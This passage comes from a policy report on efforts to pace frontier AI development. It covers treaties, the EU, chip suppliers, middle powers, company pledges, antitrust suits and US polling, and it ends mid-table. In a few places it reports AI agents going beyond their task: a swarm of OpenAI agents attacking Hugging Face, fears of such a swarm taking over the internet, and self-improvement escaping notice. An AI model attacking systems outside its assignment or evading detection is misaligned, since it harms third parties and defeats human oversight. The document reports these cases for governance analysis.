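Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed the Call by 22 September. None of the 20 original signers is home to a leading frontier developer, so although the Call is good evidence that they see a danger, it is hard to infer from it what they would give up to reduce that danger.

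### A convention, a declaration and a compact

Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore something more formal, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves the limits to later agreements, called protocols.

How long it takes to get from a framework convention to binding limits depends on whether the main producers want them. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits, but with American support governments agreed to limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The 1992 climate convention led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005 without the United States.

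Balakrishnan does not want the convention to stop AI development. "It is too late to call for a halt," he said, citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies stand to make. These are reasons to think a halt is infeasible, and they would mostly no longer apply if the United States and China agreed to stop. But he also compared rules to the brakes of a fast car, which let the driver go faster safely, so Singapore probably would not push for a halt even then.

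He named the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples of institutions whose functions an AI body might copy. The telecommunication union sets technical standards and manages radio frequencies, while the atomic agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites and can report a state to the Security Council. An AI agency with powers similar to the atomic agency's would need to enter data centres, most of which are in the United States.

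Britain has chosen a smaller forum. It takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
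- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the guardrails slows anyone down, which is odd given the advice Burnham received. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes a letter to him from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its leaders wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement might come only after it had begun. If they are right, a compact that relies on incident reports could respond too late, and a government that took the letter literally would want limits in place beforehand.

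Burnham's idea of Britain's role helps explain the mildness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham sees the country as an "honest broker" between the EU, the United States and China, and that he planned to assure Trump of a measured approach. A broker has to start from terms that no side rejects at once. Britain is also an unusual middle power, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. So far Britain has mainly contributed money and expertise. Its latest budget added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries.

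France organised a third text, the Paris Declaration, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, without Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone, and notes that the list was still open. Another important difference is that only the Dutch version includes verification among the areas that need immediate results.

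The declaration goes further on training than the Call does. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but neither version lists Google, xAI or any Chinese company. The declaration sets no penalties for breaking the promise. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement.

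| Text | Participants | Form | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Appeal | States would meet when models cross a threshold |
| UN framework convention | Any UN member | Treaty, with details in later protocols | Undecided, but Singapore thinks a halt is too late |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Political promise | Developers keep the means to shut down a run |
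| Manchester Compact | G20 members | International agreement sought for 2027 | None in the four guardrails |

Either pivotal state could block Britain's compact, because both belong to the G20, which works by consensus. Washington has already asked the group not to create bodies to govern AI. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs both states on board. A majority of UN members could adopt Singapore's convention over American objections, but it would not bind the United States until the United States joined, so it could come into force and change very little.

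### The European Union as regulator and customer

The EU already has a binding law on frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can order a model off the European market. The threshold is ten times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, but it only triggers these duties, and a company that fulfils them may train a model of any size.

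The law applies to models that a company puts on the European market, wherever it trained them. It therefore largely does not cover an American developer that keeps its best model for its own research.

The same Commission wants Europe to have more computing power. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Even if the chips were no faster than H100s and ran at half their peak speed, a gigafactory would reach MIRI's cap in under six hours. Under that cap, Europe would have paid for training centres that could still run existing models but could not train frontier ones.

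Most of the chips will have to come from Nvidia, which gives Washington leverage over European regulators. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American technology companies. The European Commission therefore has to consider whether fining an American developer would put Europe's chip supply at risk. Three months later the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, after complaints from European companies as well as from Washington. It left the duties on frontier models largely in place, so the pressure has softened European regulation but not reversed it.

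Europe can easily accept testing rules because it already has them. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would waste much of its investment. A cap near 10^26 FLOP would suit it best, because it would probably leave European developers room to grow while American ones soon had to stop. The EU resembles China in this respect, and American hawks would object for the same reasons.

The EU also finds it hard to act as one state. Only eight of its 27 members signed the Call at launch, and France, home of the developer Mistral, was not among them. The EU can change trade rules by a qualified majority, but sanctioning a violator requires unanimity, so a single member could block it.

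### The states that supply the chips

Four economies without a leading frontier developer could do more than sign statements, because nobody can make the best AI chips without them.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes, and the engineers who service them | Sales by its most valuable company, and the American parts ASML needs |
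| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips, made by TSMC | Its most important industry, and American support against China |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Its chip exports, about a quarter of all its exports in 2025 |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals and specialised equipment for chip factories | Equipment sales, and supplies of Chinese rare earths |

The Netherlands or Taiwan alone could in theory slow the growth of frontier compute everywhere, but these suppliers have used that power where the United States wanted them to. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened their export controls in 2023 after the United States asked them to. None of the four suppliers has withheld chip technology from the United States to change American policy.

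Even the attempts against other countries were costly. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips, and South Korea then spent heavily on developing its own suppliers. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order within two months. An embargo on frontier chips would set off a much larger dispute.

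An embargo would also act slowly, because stopping deliveries doesn't switch off the chips that buyers already have, most of which are in the United States. It would be a poor way to stop a training run next month but a fairly good way to limit the size of runs in three years.

Taiwan has the further problem of not being a UN member. It could not join a UN convention as an ordinary state, and China would object to any text that treated it as one. But a regime that tracks chips from the factory can hardly leave out the place where most of them are made, so the drafters would need something like the World Trade Organization's solution, which was to admit Taiwan as a customs territory.

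The suppliers' support has been uneven. Only the Netherlands signed the Call at launch. The Netherlands and Japan both signed the Paris Declaration, while South Korea and Taiwan appear on neither list. The suppliers do cooperate on supply chains. Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI, in December 2025, and nine governments concluded a supply-chain pact in November 2026. But a government that has promised its partners reliable deliveries will find it harder to withhold them from a partner that trains too large a model.

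A cheaper and probably more useful option would be for the suppliers to make registration of every advanced chip a condition of sale, and to pass the records to whoever runs the verification. They would lose little revenue, because buyers would still get their chips. China would be suspicious, as it was of tracking features in Nvidia's chips, but it might trust a register in The Hague more than one in Washington.

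### India, the Gulf states and developing countries

India's government usually talks about access to AI before limits on it. In Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the global South. Guidelines that India published that November include "innovation over restraint" among their principles. The first global AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, was about safety, but India called the one it hosted in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit.

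India could accept shared testing without contradicting any of this. It would be much less likely to accept a cap before it had a frontier developer, and its nuclear history gives it reason to think that holding out works. It stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 40 years, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology anyway. Getting India to sign would probably require offering it access at the start and making clear that holdouts will not get access later.

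The Gulf states have more to lose from a cap than most countries without a leading developer. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia has founded a state-backed AI company, Humain. The UAE and Bahrain nevertheless signed the Call through their foreign ministers, though Saudi Arabia did not sign at launch.

Inspection might be less of a burden for the UAE than it seems. When the US Commerce Department allowed the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each in November 2025, it attached strict security and reporting conditions. The Saudi and Emirati governments have therefore already accepted some foreign oversight of their chips in return for supply. They are also unlikely to join any regime that the United States opposes, because it could stop the next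 delivery.

Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration. The Call reflects their interests as well as Europe's, because its signers want stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to the benefits of AI. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 had proposed a $60 billion fund to build up AI on the continent. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked the General Assembly in September for a common international legal framework. Balakrishnan told the assembly that any lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models, great wealth or large arsenals.

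Many of these governments can choose among foreign backers, and some helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A developing country can sign a European appeal in September and accept Chinese models and training in October. It would have no good reason to give up what either side offers for a cap that brings it no benefit.

### Building a frontier model together

Some politicians and researchers would rather have middle powers pool their money to build their own frontier models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies. He also signed the Call in September. He may see no conflict between the two positions, since a state with its own model has less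 to fear from rules set by others.

Germany, Canada and Japan could afford the chips to train one frontier model without much trouble. A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's largest released model, would take about 70,000 H100s running at half speed for 100 days. At 2025 prices those chips would cost roughly $2.2 billion, not counting buildings, electricity and staff.

But besides a single run, a developer has to pay for chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, and for researchers, whom American companies pay extremely well. The target is also rising, and Nesov's guess for the next generation is five times as large. European governments set up Airbus in 1970, and it didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. A coalition that needed even a tenth of that time would be several generations of models behind.

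If the project succeeded, it could make the race more dangerous. The earlier example from the model by Armstrong and colleagues had two fully hostile teams that knew nothing of any team's capability. Adding a third team raises the probability of disaster from 25% to 50%. The calculation overstates the effect of a project that starts far behind, because the model draws every team's capability from the same range. But a new team would still raise the risk unless it was much more careful than the others and could persuade them to copy it.

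A joint project would also change what its members want. Each would acquire a developer with staff, investors and a reason to oppose limits, so G would rise. A treaty would then need the agreement of three frontier powers instead of two. The members would have more bargaining power because they could offer to limit their own project, but they might no longer want to do so.

Middle powers could get most of the independence they want for less than it would cost to train a joint frontier model. They could pool data centres to run open-weight models, so that no foreign government could cut them off from AI altogether, and pool testers so that they did not have to rely on American evaluations. Neither requires a new frontier training run, so a government that also wants a binding regime would do better to spend its money this way. A joint frontier model is easier to justify if a government expects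 the negotiations to fail.

### Starting without Washington and Beijing

Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes a discussion of how middle powers can have influence without controlling where frontier AI comes from. These countries cannot cap training by themselves. The United States and China have about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022, so a treaty among everyone else would cover less than a fifth of it.

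Middle powers have made arms treaties without the great powers before. The 1997 convention against landmines, which Canada promoted, led its members to destroy more than 50 million mines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. It achieved this because its members had mines to destroy. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, in force since 2021, has no nuclear-armed members and has not removed any warheads. A training cap without the pivotal states would be more like the nuclear ban than the landmine convention.

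Even the landmine convention has lost members. Finland, which helped to launch the Call for Control, left the convention in January 2026 because it feared Russia, a neighbour that had never joined. Other governments would reason the same way about AI if they had a frontier programme to give up.

The middle powers can restrict AI developers' access to their customers. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. How much this achieves depends on the cost of complying. Suppose that a coalition's market provides 20% of a developer's revenue. The developer would accept independent testing that cost it 2% of revenue, but it would leave the market rather than skip the next generation of models at a cost of 40%. These figures are illustrative, but market access is better suited to enforcing tests than a cap. Exclusion would also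 deprive the coalition's own companies of the models, and the American government might retaliate.

These states could also prepare a regime for others to join. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, 2026) recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks and red lines that governments agree on in advance and can adopt quickly in a crisis. Singapore's convention could supply the text, Britain's institute the testing methods, and the Netherlands and Taiwan a register of chips. This work doesn't require American or Chinese permission, and it would shorten negotiations if the two governments changed their minds.

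If the United States and China paused frontier AI training together, other countries would gain bargaining power over time. The two could do without Europe, India and the Gulf on the first day, but would need them by the third year if Scher and colleagues are right about how fast others would catch up. A middle power that wants chips or access in return for its signature may therefore get better terms by waiting until the United States and China have signed.

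## What AI developers, chipmakers and investors stand to gain or lose

Governments would sign a binding regime, but private companies would bear the first costs because they train nearly all frontier models and own most of the chips. In 2026, some of them asked for limits anyway. Their reasons matter to governments because companies can help write and enforce a rule they want, and they have plenty of money to fight one they oppose.

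### Why a company might want a rule it would not adopt alone

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the CEO, Amodei, as calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead that waits six weeks alone loses nearly half of it. If a law makes its rivals wait too, the company keeps its whole lead but still starts earning money from its next model six weeks later than planned.

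A company that slows down alone also improves safety less than if everyone slowed down, because its rivals go on building models as dangerous as before. A company can therefore refuse to slow down alone and ask for a law that slows everyone without contradicting itself.

A common speed limit could even raise the leader's profits. As with the United States and China, the follower would take longer to catch up, and the leader could keep charging for the best model in the meantime. Under a training cap, the lead would disappear and customers would choose mainly on price. A leading company should therefore prefer a speed limit, and a follower a cap.

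### How a limit would affect different firms

| Firm | Common speed limit | Low training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Keeps its lead for longer, but earns new revenue later | Loses its lead once rivals reach the cap |
| Follower | Takes longer to catch up | Catches up, then competes on price |
| Open-weight developer | Little change unless the rules cover releases | Can match the best closed models, if it may still publish |
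| Chipmaker | Slower growth in orders for training | Far fewer orders for training |
| Cloud and data-centre owner | Slower growth in demand from developers | Has to find other uses for its largest clusters |
| Investor | Later returns | Large losses on companies priced for future models |

Leading developers have promised to pay for growth that a cap would prevent. *Who Can Say No?* estimates that Anthropic has $517 billion of compute agreements, which would come to about $1 billion a week if spread evenly over ten years. Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers during a halt, but it might not need as many. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company boasted of a $30 trillion market while preparing its share offering, when it had been profitable for only two quarters in a row. That market is about as large as US annual economic output, and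 no company could capture much of it with today's models.

Nvidia sold $51.2 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to October 2025, about 90% of its revenue. In 2024 it estimated that roughly 40% of its data-centre sales went to running models, which a training cap would not restrict. If that share still held, training would account for about $31 billion a quarter. The share for running models has probably grown since, so Nvidia might lose less than that under a cap, though customers would also buy fewer chips for running models if the models never improved.

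A treaty could partly compensate Nvidia for lost training sales. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that China's AI market would soon be worth about $50 billion a year. A deal that loosened chip export controls in exchange for a cap on training would open that market to Nvidia, but it would replace at most two fifths of the lost sales, and only if Nvidia won every Chinese order. Chinese buyers have shown little interest in the chips that Washington allows Nvidia to sell them.

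Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect capital spending that year of about $200 billion, Alphabet $175 to 185 billion and Meta $115 to 135 billion. Most of the total, about half a trillion dollars, was for data centres and their equipment. If a regime restricted frontier training, these companies would still have other customers and could use the data centres to run existing models. Oracle is more vulnerable because it depends so heavily on OpenAI, which agreed in 2025 to buy computing power that news reports valued at about $300 billion over five years. If OpenAI could not sell better models, it might be unable to pay.

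The firms also own parts of each other. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. A cap would therefore hurt Nvidia as both a supplier and a shareholder.

Open-weight developers could gain quite a lot from a cap that limited only training. Closed competitors would lose the advantage that lets them charge high prices, since customers could run a free model of similar quality. A ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models would remove that gain, so open-weight developers would care more about the rules on release than about how many FLOP the cap allowed.

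### From "untenable" to a request for brakes

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that it almost emerged by itself from enough data and computation. He also thought authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, because nobody had a way to enforce a halt.

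Others at Anthropic saw more value in restraint. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, March 2026) described the ability to hold back AI development as one of three things that safety depends on. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development or stop it for a while, in a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reprinted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors. The company promised research into the systems that a credible pause would need, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it would also organise a debate about how verification might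 work. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) overstated this position by saying that Anthropic was urging a global pause.

That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by independent experts, with the government able to block unsafe releases. He thought stricter rules might become necessary if models came to resemble nuclear materials, but he did not want to go further than the evidence supported.

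Employees were the next to ask for a way to slow AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The total later reached 1,386. One signer, Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had made chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, wrote that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Many signers own shares in their employers, so a slowdown could cost them money, but the statement asks only for tools and does not commit anyone to use them.

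### The September appeal

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

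Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He expected some of the coordination between companies to need government support.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the others responded quickly. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve that they needed to pace the frontier. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

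The tech leaders had endorsed a direction, but few promised anything specific. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and that OpenAI made the same commitment. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Musk's support is weak evidence that he would accept a limit. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he launched his own AI company that July.

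In the essay, Amodei answered only part of what he had said in January. He still had no way to make China comply, so he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies were ahead. According to Parekh, he thinks that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. But he hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. By his own figures, democracies acting alone could provide at most one year, and usually less. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead, which he hopes to get through export controls.

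### What the companies have done since

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord supports evaluators but does little to control the pace of AI development. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting, and adds that the White House was considering whether to make the promises binding.

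In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, and METR was free to disclose the removals. But Anthropic would probably also resist showing the evidence to an international inspectorate with Chinese members.

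The steps Amodei announced on 30 November went further than the September promise. Besides the 14-day wait and the delay to pretraining, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and began moving over 100 more. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

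Amodei presents these steps as experiments. The 14-day wait is by far the weakest of them. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that dangerous AI is still six model generations away, but even then the waits would add up to only 84 days.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. About a week after the appeal, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026)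 describes the possible victims as paying subscribers.

The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and praise for the same essay from four executives may not be enough, since each may have decided independently. If there was an agreement, though, good intentions would be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding and argued that low-priced engineering endangered the public. The Court left it to Congress to decide whether competition was too dangerous.

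AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration thinks they want to protect their own position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate implies. For instance, they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. If Miller is right, they need at most a narrow exemption for limits on pace, and a request for a broad one deserves suspicion.

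An older paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways developers could pause when a model fails a safety test: voluntarily under public pressure, by collective agreement, on the verdict of a shared auditor, or because the law requires it. Collective agreement carries the greatest antitrust risk, while a legal requirement carries almost none because a company that obeys a statute is not colluding with its competitors. Companies that want a common limit therefore have a good reason to ask for a binding one, and a treaty backed by domestic laws would provide it without an antitrust exemption.

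### The opponents' case

Parekh reports that Huang dissented from the September appeal, and he had raised objections before it. In June 2025 he said in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that people make a technology safe by developing it in the open. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that stories about the end of the world had done real damage by discouraging investment that would make AI safer. He also thought executives who ask governments for more regulation have a conflict of interest.

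The argument for openness is reasonable for ordinary software, where more people checking the code find more faults. It is weaker for a model that could help make a weapon, because nobody can withdraw the model after someone finds the fault. The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, though the damage was small. Huang's conflict of interest is as large as anyone's, since Nvidia profits when all the developers race.

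Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Two weeks later he said at the White House that companies had agreed to several layers of audits and controls, and that the public would not trust the technology without them. He seems willing to let others check Meta's models as long as they do not limit how fast Meta develops them.

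Supporters of pacing have a harder time answering Aidan Gomez's complaint about who would set the limits. His Canadian company, Cohere, has no say in what American companies agree among themselves, and those companies could choose a threshold that suited their own next models. This complaint applies mainly to Amodei's second step, in which companies help set common limits. A treaty that gave Canada a vote would partly address his objection.

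The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open the option for careful companies to build dangerous AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues that this is functionally the same as a plan to dominate everyone else. Amodei rejects the idea of rushing to build safe AI first, but concedes in his second essay that his strategy works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

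### Self-interest or sincere concern?

Sacks and others accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. The charge is hard to test because a sincere company and a selfish one would often ask for the same rule. Both might support compulsory tests, which reduce danger and are easier for a rich company to afford. Better evidence comes from cases where safety and profit conflict.

Who gains depends partly on who has to stop using the best model. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), suggested in June that the leading company should not use its top model for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard opposes a slowdown and meant this as a test of those who say they want one. Anthropic was then doing the opposite. Its 14-day wait is a very small move towards Howard's rule, but a legal wait of 60 to 90 days could be a larger one, depending on the drafting.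 If only models that advance the frontier trigger the wait, followers can use those weeks to catch up. A company that wanted to entrench itself would instead insist that every company wait after each of its own improvements, because the leader would then keep its lead.

Anthropic's positions also give some reason to doubt that it is seeking regulatory capture. The California and New York laws it supported apply certain duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, though startups doubt that this spares them the cost. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, whereas a firm seeking capture would be more likely to want one national rulebook that it could influence.

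Anthropic's support for export controls looks more self-interested, because the controls hold back the Chinese companies whose cheap open-weight models compete with its own. Amodei may sincerely fear a Chinese lead, but the policy that addresses this fear also helps his company's profits. Offering to support an equal ceiling for American and Chinese developers would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic would lose its lead, but Amodei has not done so. He still calls a halt undesirable, partly because he believes that careful developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

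Anthropic's concern is probably sincere, since it has already delayed a model and held back releases that would have earned it money. Its interests may still explain which limits it prefers. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but thinks a company that is winning the AI race should not set the pace. That objection is sounder than doubting Amodei's sincerity, because a government can act on it without having to judge his motives.

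### Lawsuits and shareholders

Liability gives developers a reason to slow down. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital, victims could sue its developer, and a company that had rushed its tests would have a weak defence. A company that had met a legal standard could argue that it had taken reasonable care. Some developers may therefore support regulation to protect themselves from lawsuits.

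Selling shares to the public has the opposite effect, because investors pay for growth. Anthropic listed its shares in November at $83, and the price dipped below that before the second essay came out. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period, the price rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, according to The Straits Times. Investors evidently did not see a six-week wait as a disaster. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a halt of several years, and some may have bought because they expected the proposed rules to favour Anthropic.

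Anthropic's directors have some protection from shareholders who dislike a delay, because the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh a public purpose against profit. Shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make raising money for chips more expensive. OpenAI avoided some of this pressure by staying private, but it also has investors and must pay for a great deal of computing power.

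### What each sector has offered

Anthropic has offered the most. Amodei would let the government block releases and internal training, and would stop a model at a capability threshold if safety had not kept up. He says the company would stop altogether if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". Neither company has publicly said how much revenue it would give up, or whether it would admit foreign inspectors. Google has supported the general direction, and Musk has said little more than that Amodei was right.

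Nvidia's dealings with Washington give a better idea of what it would accept than its public statements do. In August 2025 it agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and in December Trump set the share at 25% for the more powerful H200. Nvidia has rejected built-in switches that would let someone disable a chip remotely, but it has developed optional software that can report a chip's location. It would apparently accept a tax and some tracking to keep a market open. It has not offered to sell fewer chips, and the companies that make its memory and processors have not said what terms they would accept either. The chemical industry, by contrast, helped governments design inspections of its plants.

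Microsoft has shown the most support of any cloud company, through Nadella's backing and its signature on the Paris Declaration. But Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have not publicly offered to let international inspectors into their data centres or to absorb the loss if a large cluster stood idle.

Venture capitalists such as Andreessen and Horowitz are paying to prevent strict rules. Pension and index funds have different interests because they own shares in nearly every large company, and would lose far more from a catastrophe than they could gain from one developer's victory. This gives them a financial reason to support a limit on all developers, even though they would oppose the same limit on any single developer. No large fund has publicly said how big a fall in AI shares it would accept in exchange for a limit on all developers.

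## What voters, workers and campaign groups would accept

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and people in several other countries want safety to come before innovation. Pollsters ask much less often what people would give up for a slower pace. A government that joins a binding regime would need to know this, because a voter who likes the idea of a pause may still object to foreign inspectors in American data centres or to selling chips to China in return for its signature.

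### Support for a slower pace

One of the best measures is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), because its sponsors recruit their panel at random and are not campaigning on AI. They polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found nearly the same share, 63%, in February. Most Americans therefore held this view months before the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown.

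Republicans who share this view may hold it less strongly. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

People who dislike the current pace of AI development could support many different policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Other polls covered particular measures. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers a pause, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised that year's statement on superintelligence, asked about AI far beyond human ability. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describe two Fox News polls that dealt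 with caution and foreign cooperation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter oversight.

| Poll | American sample and date | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
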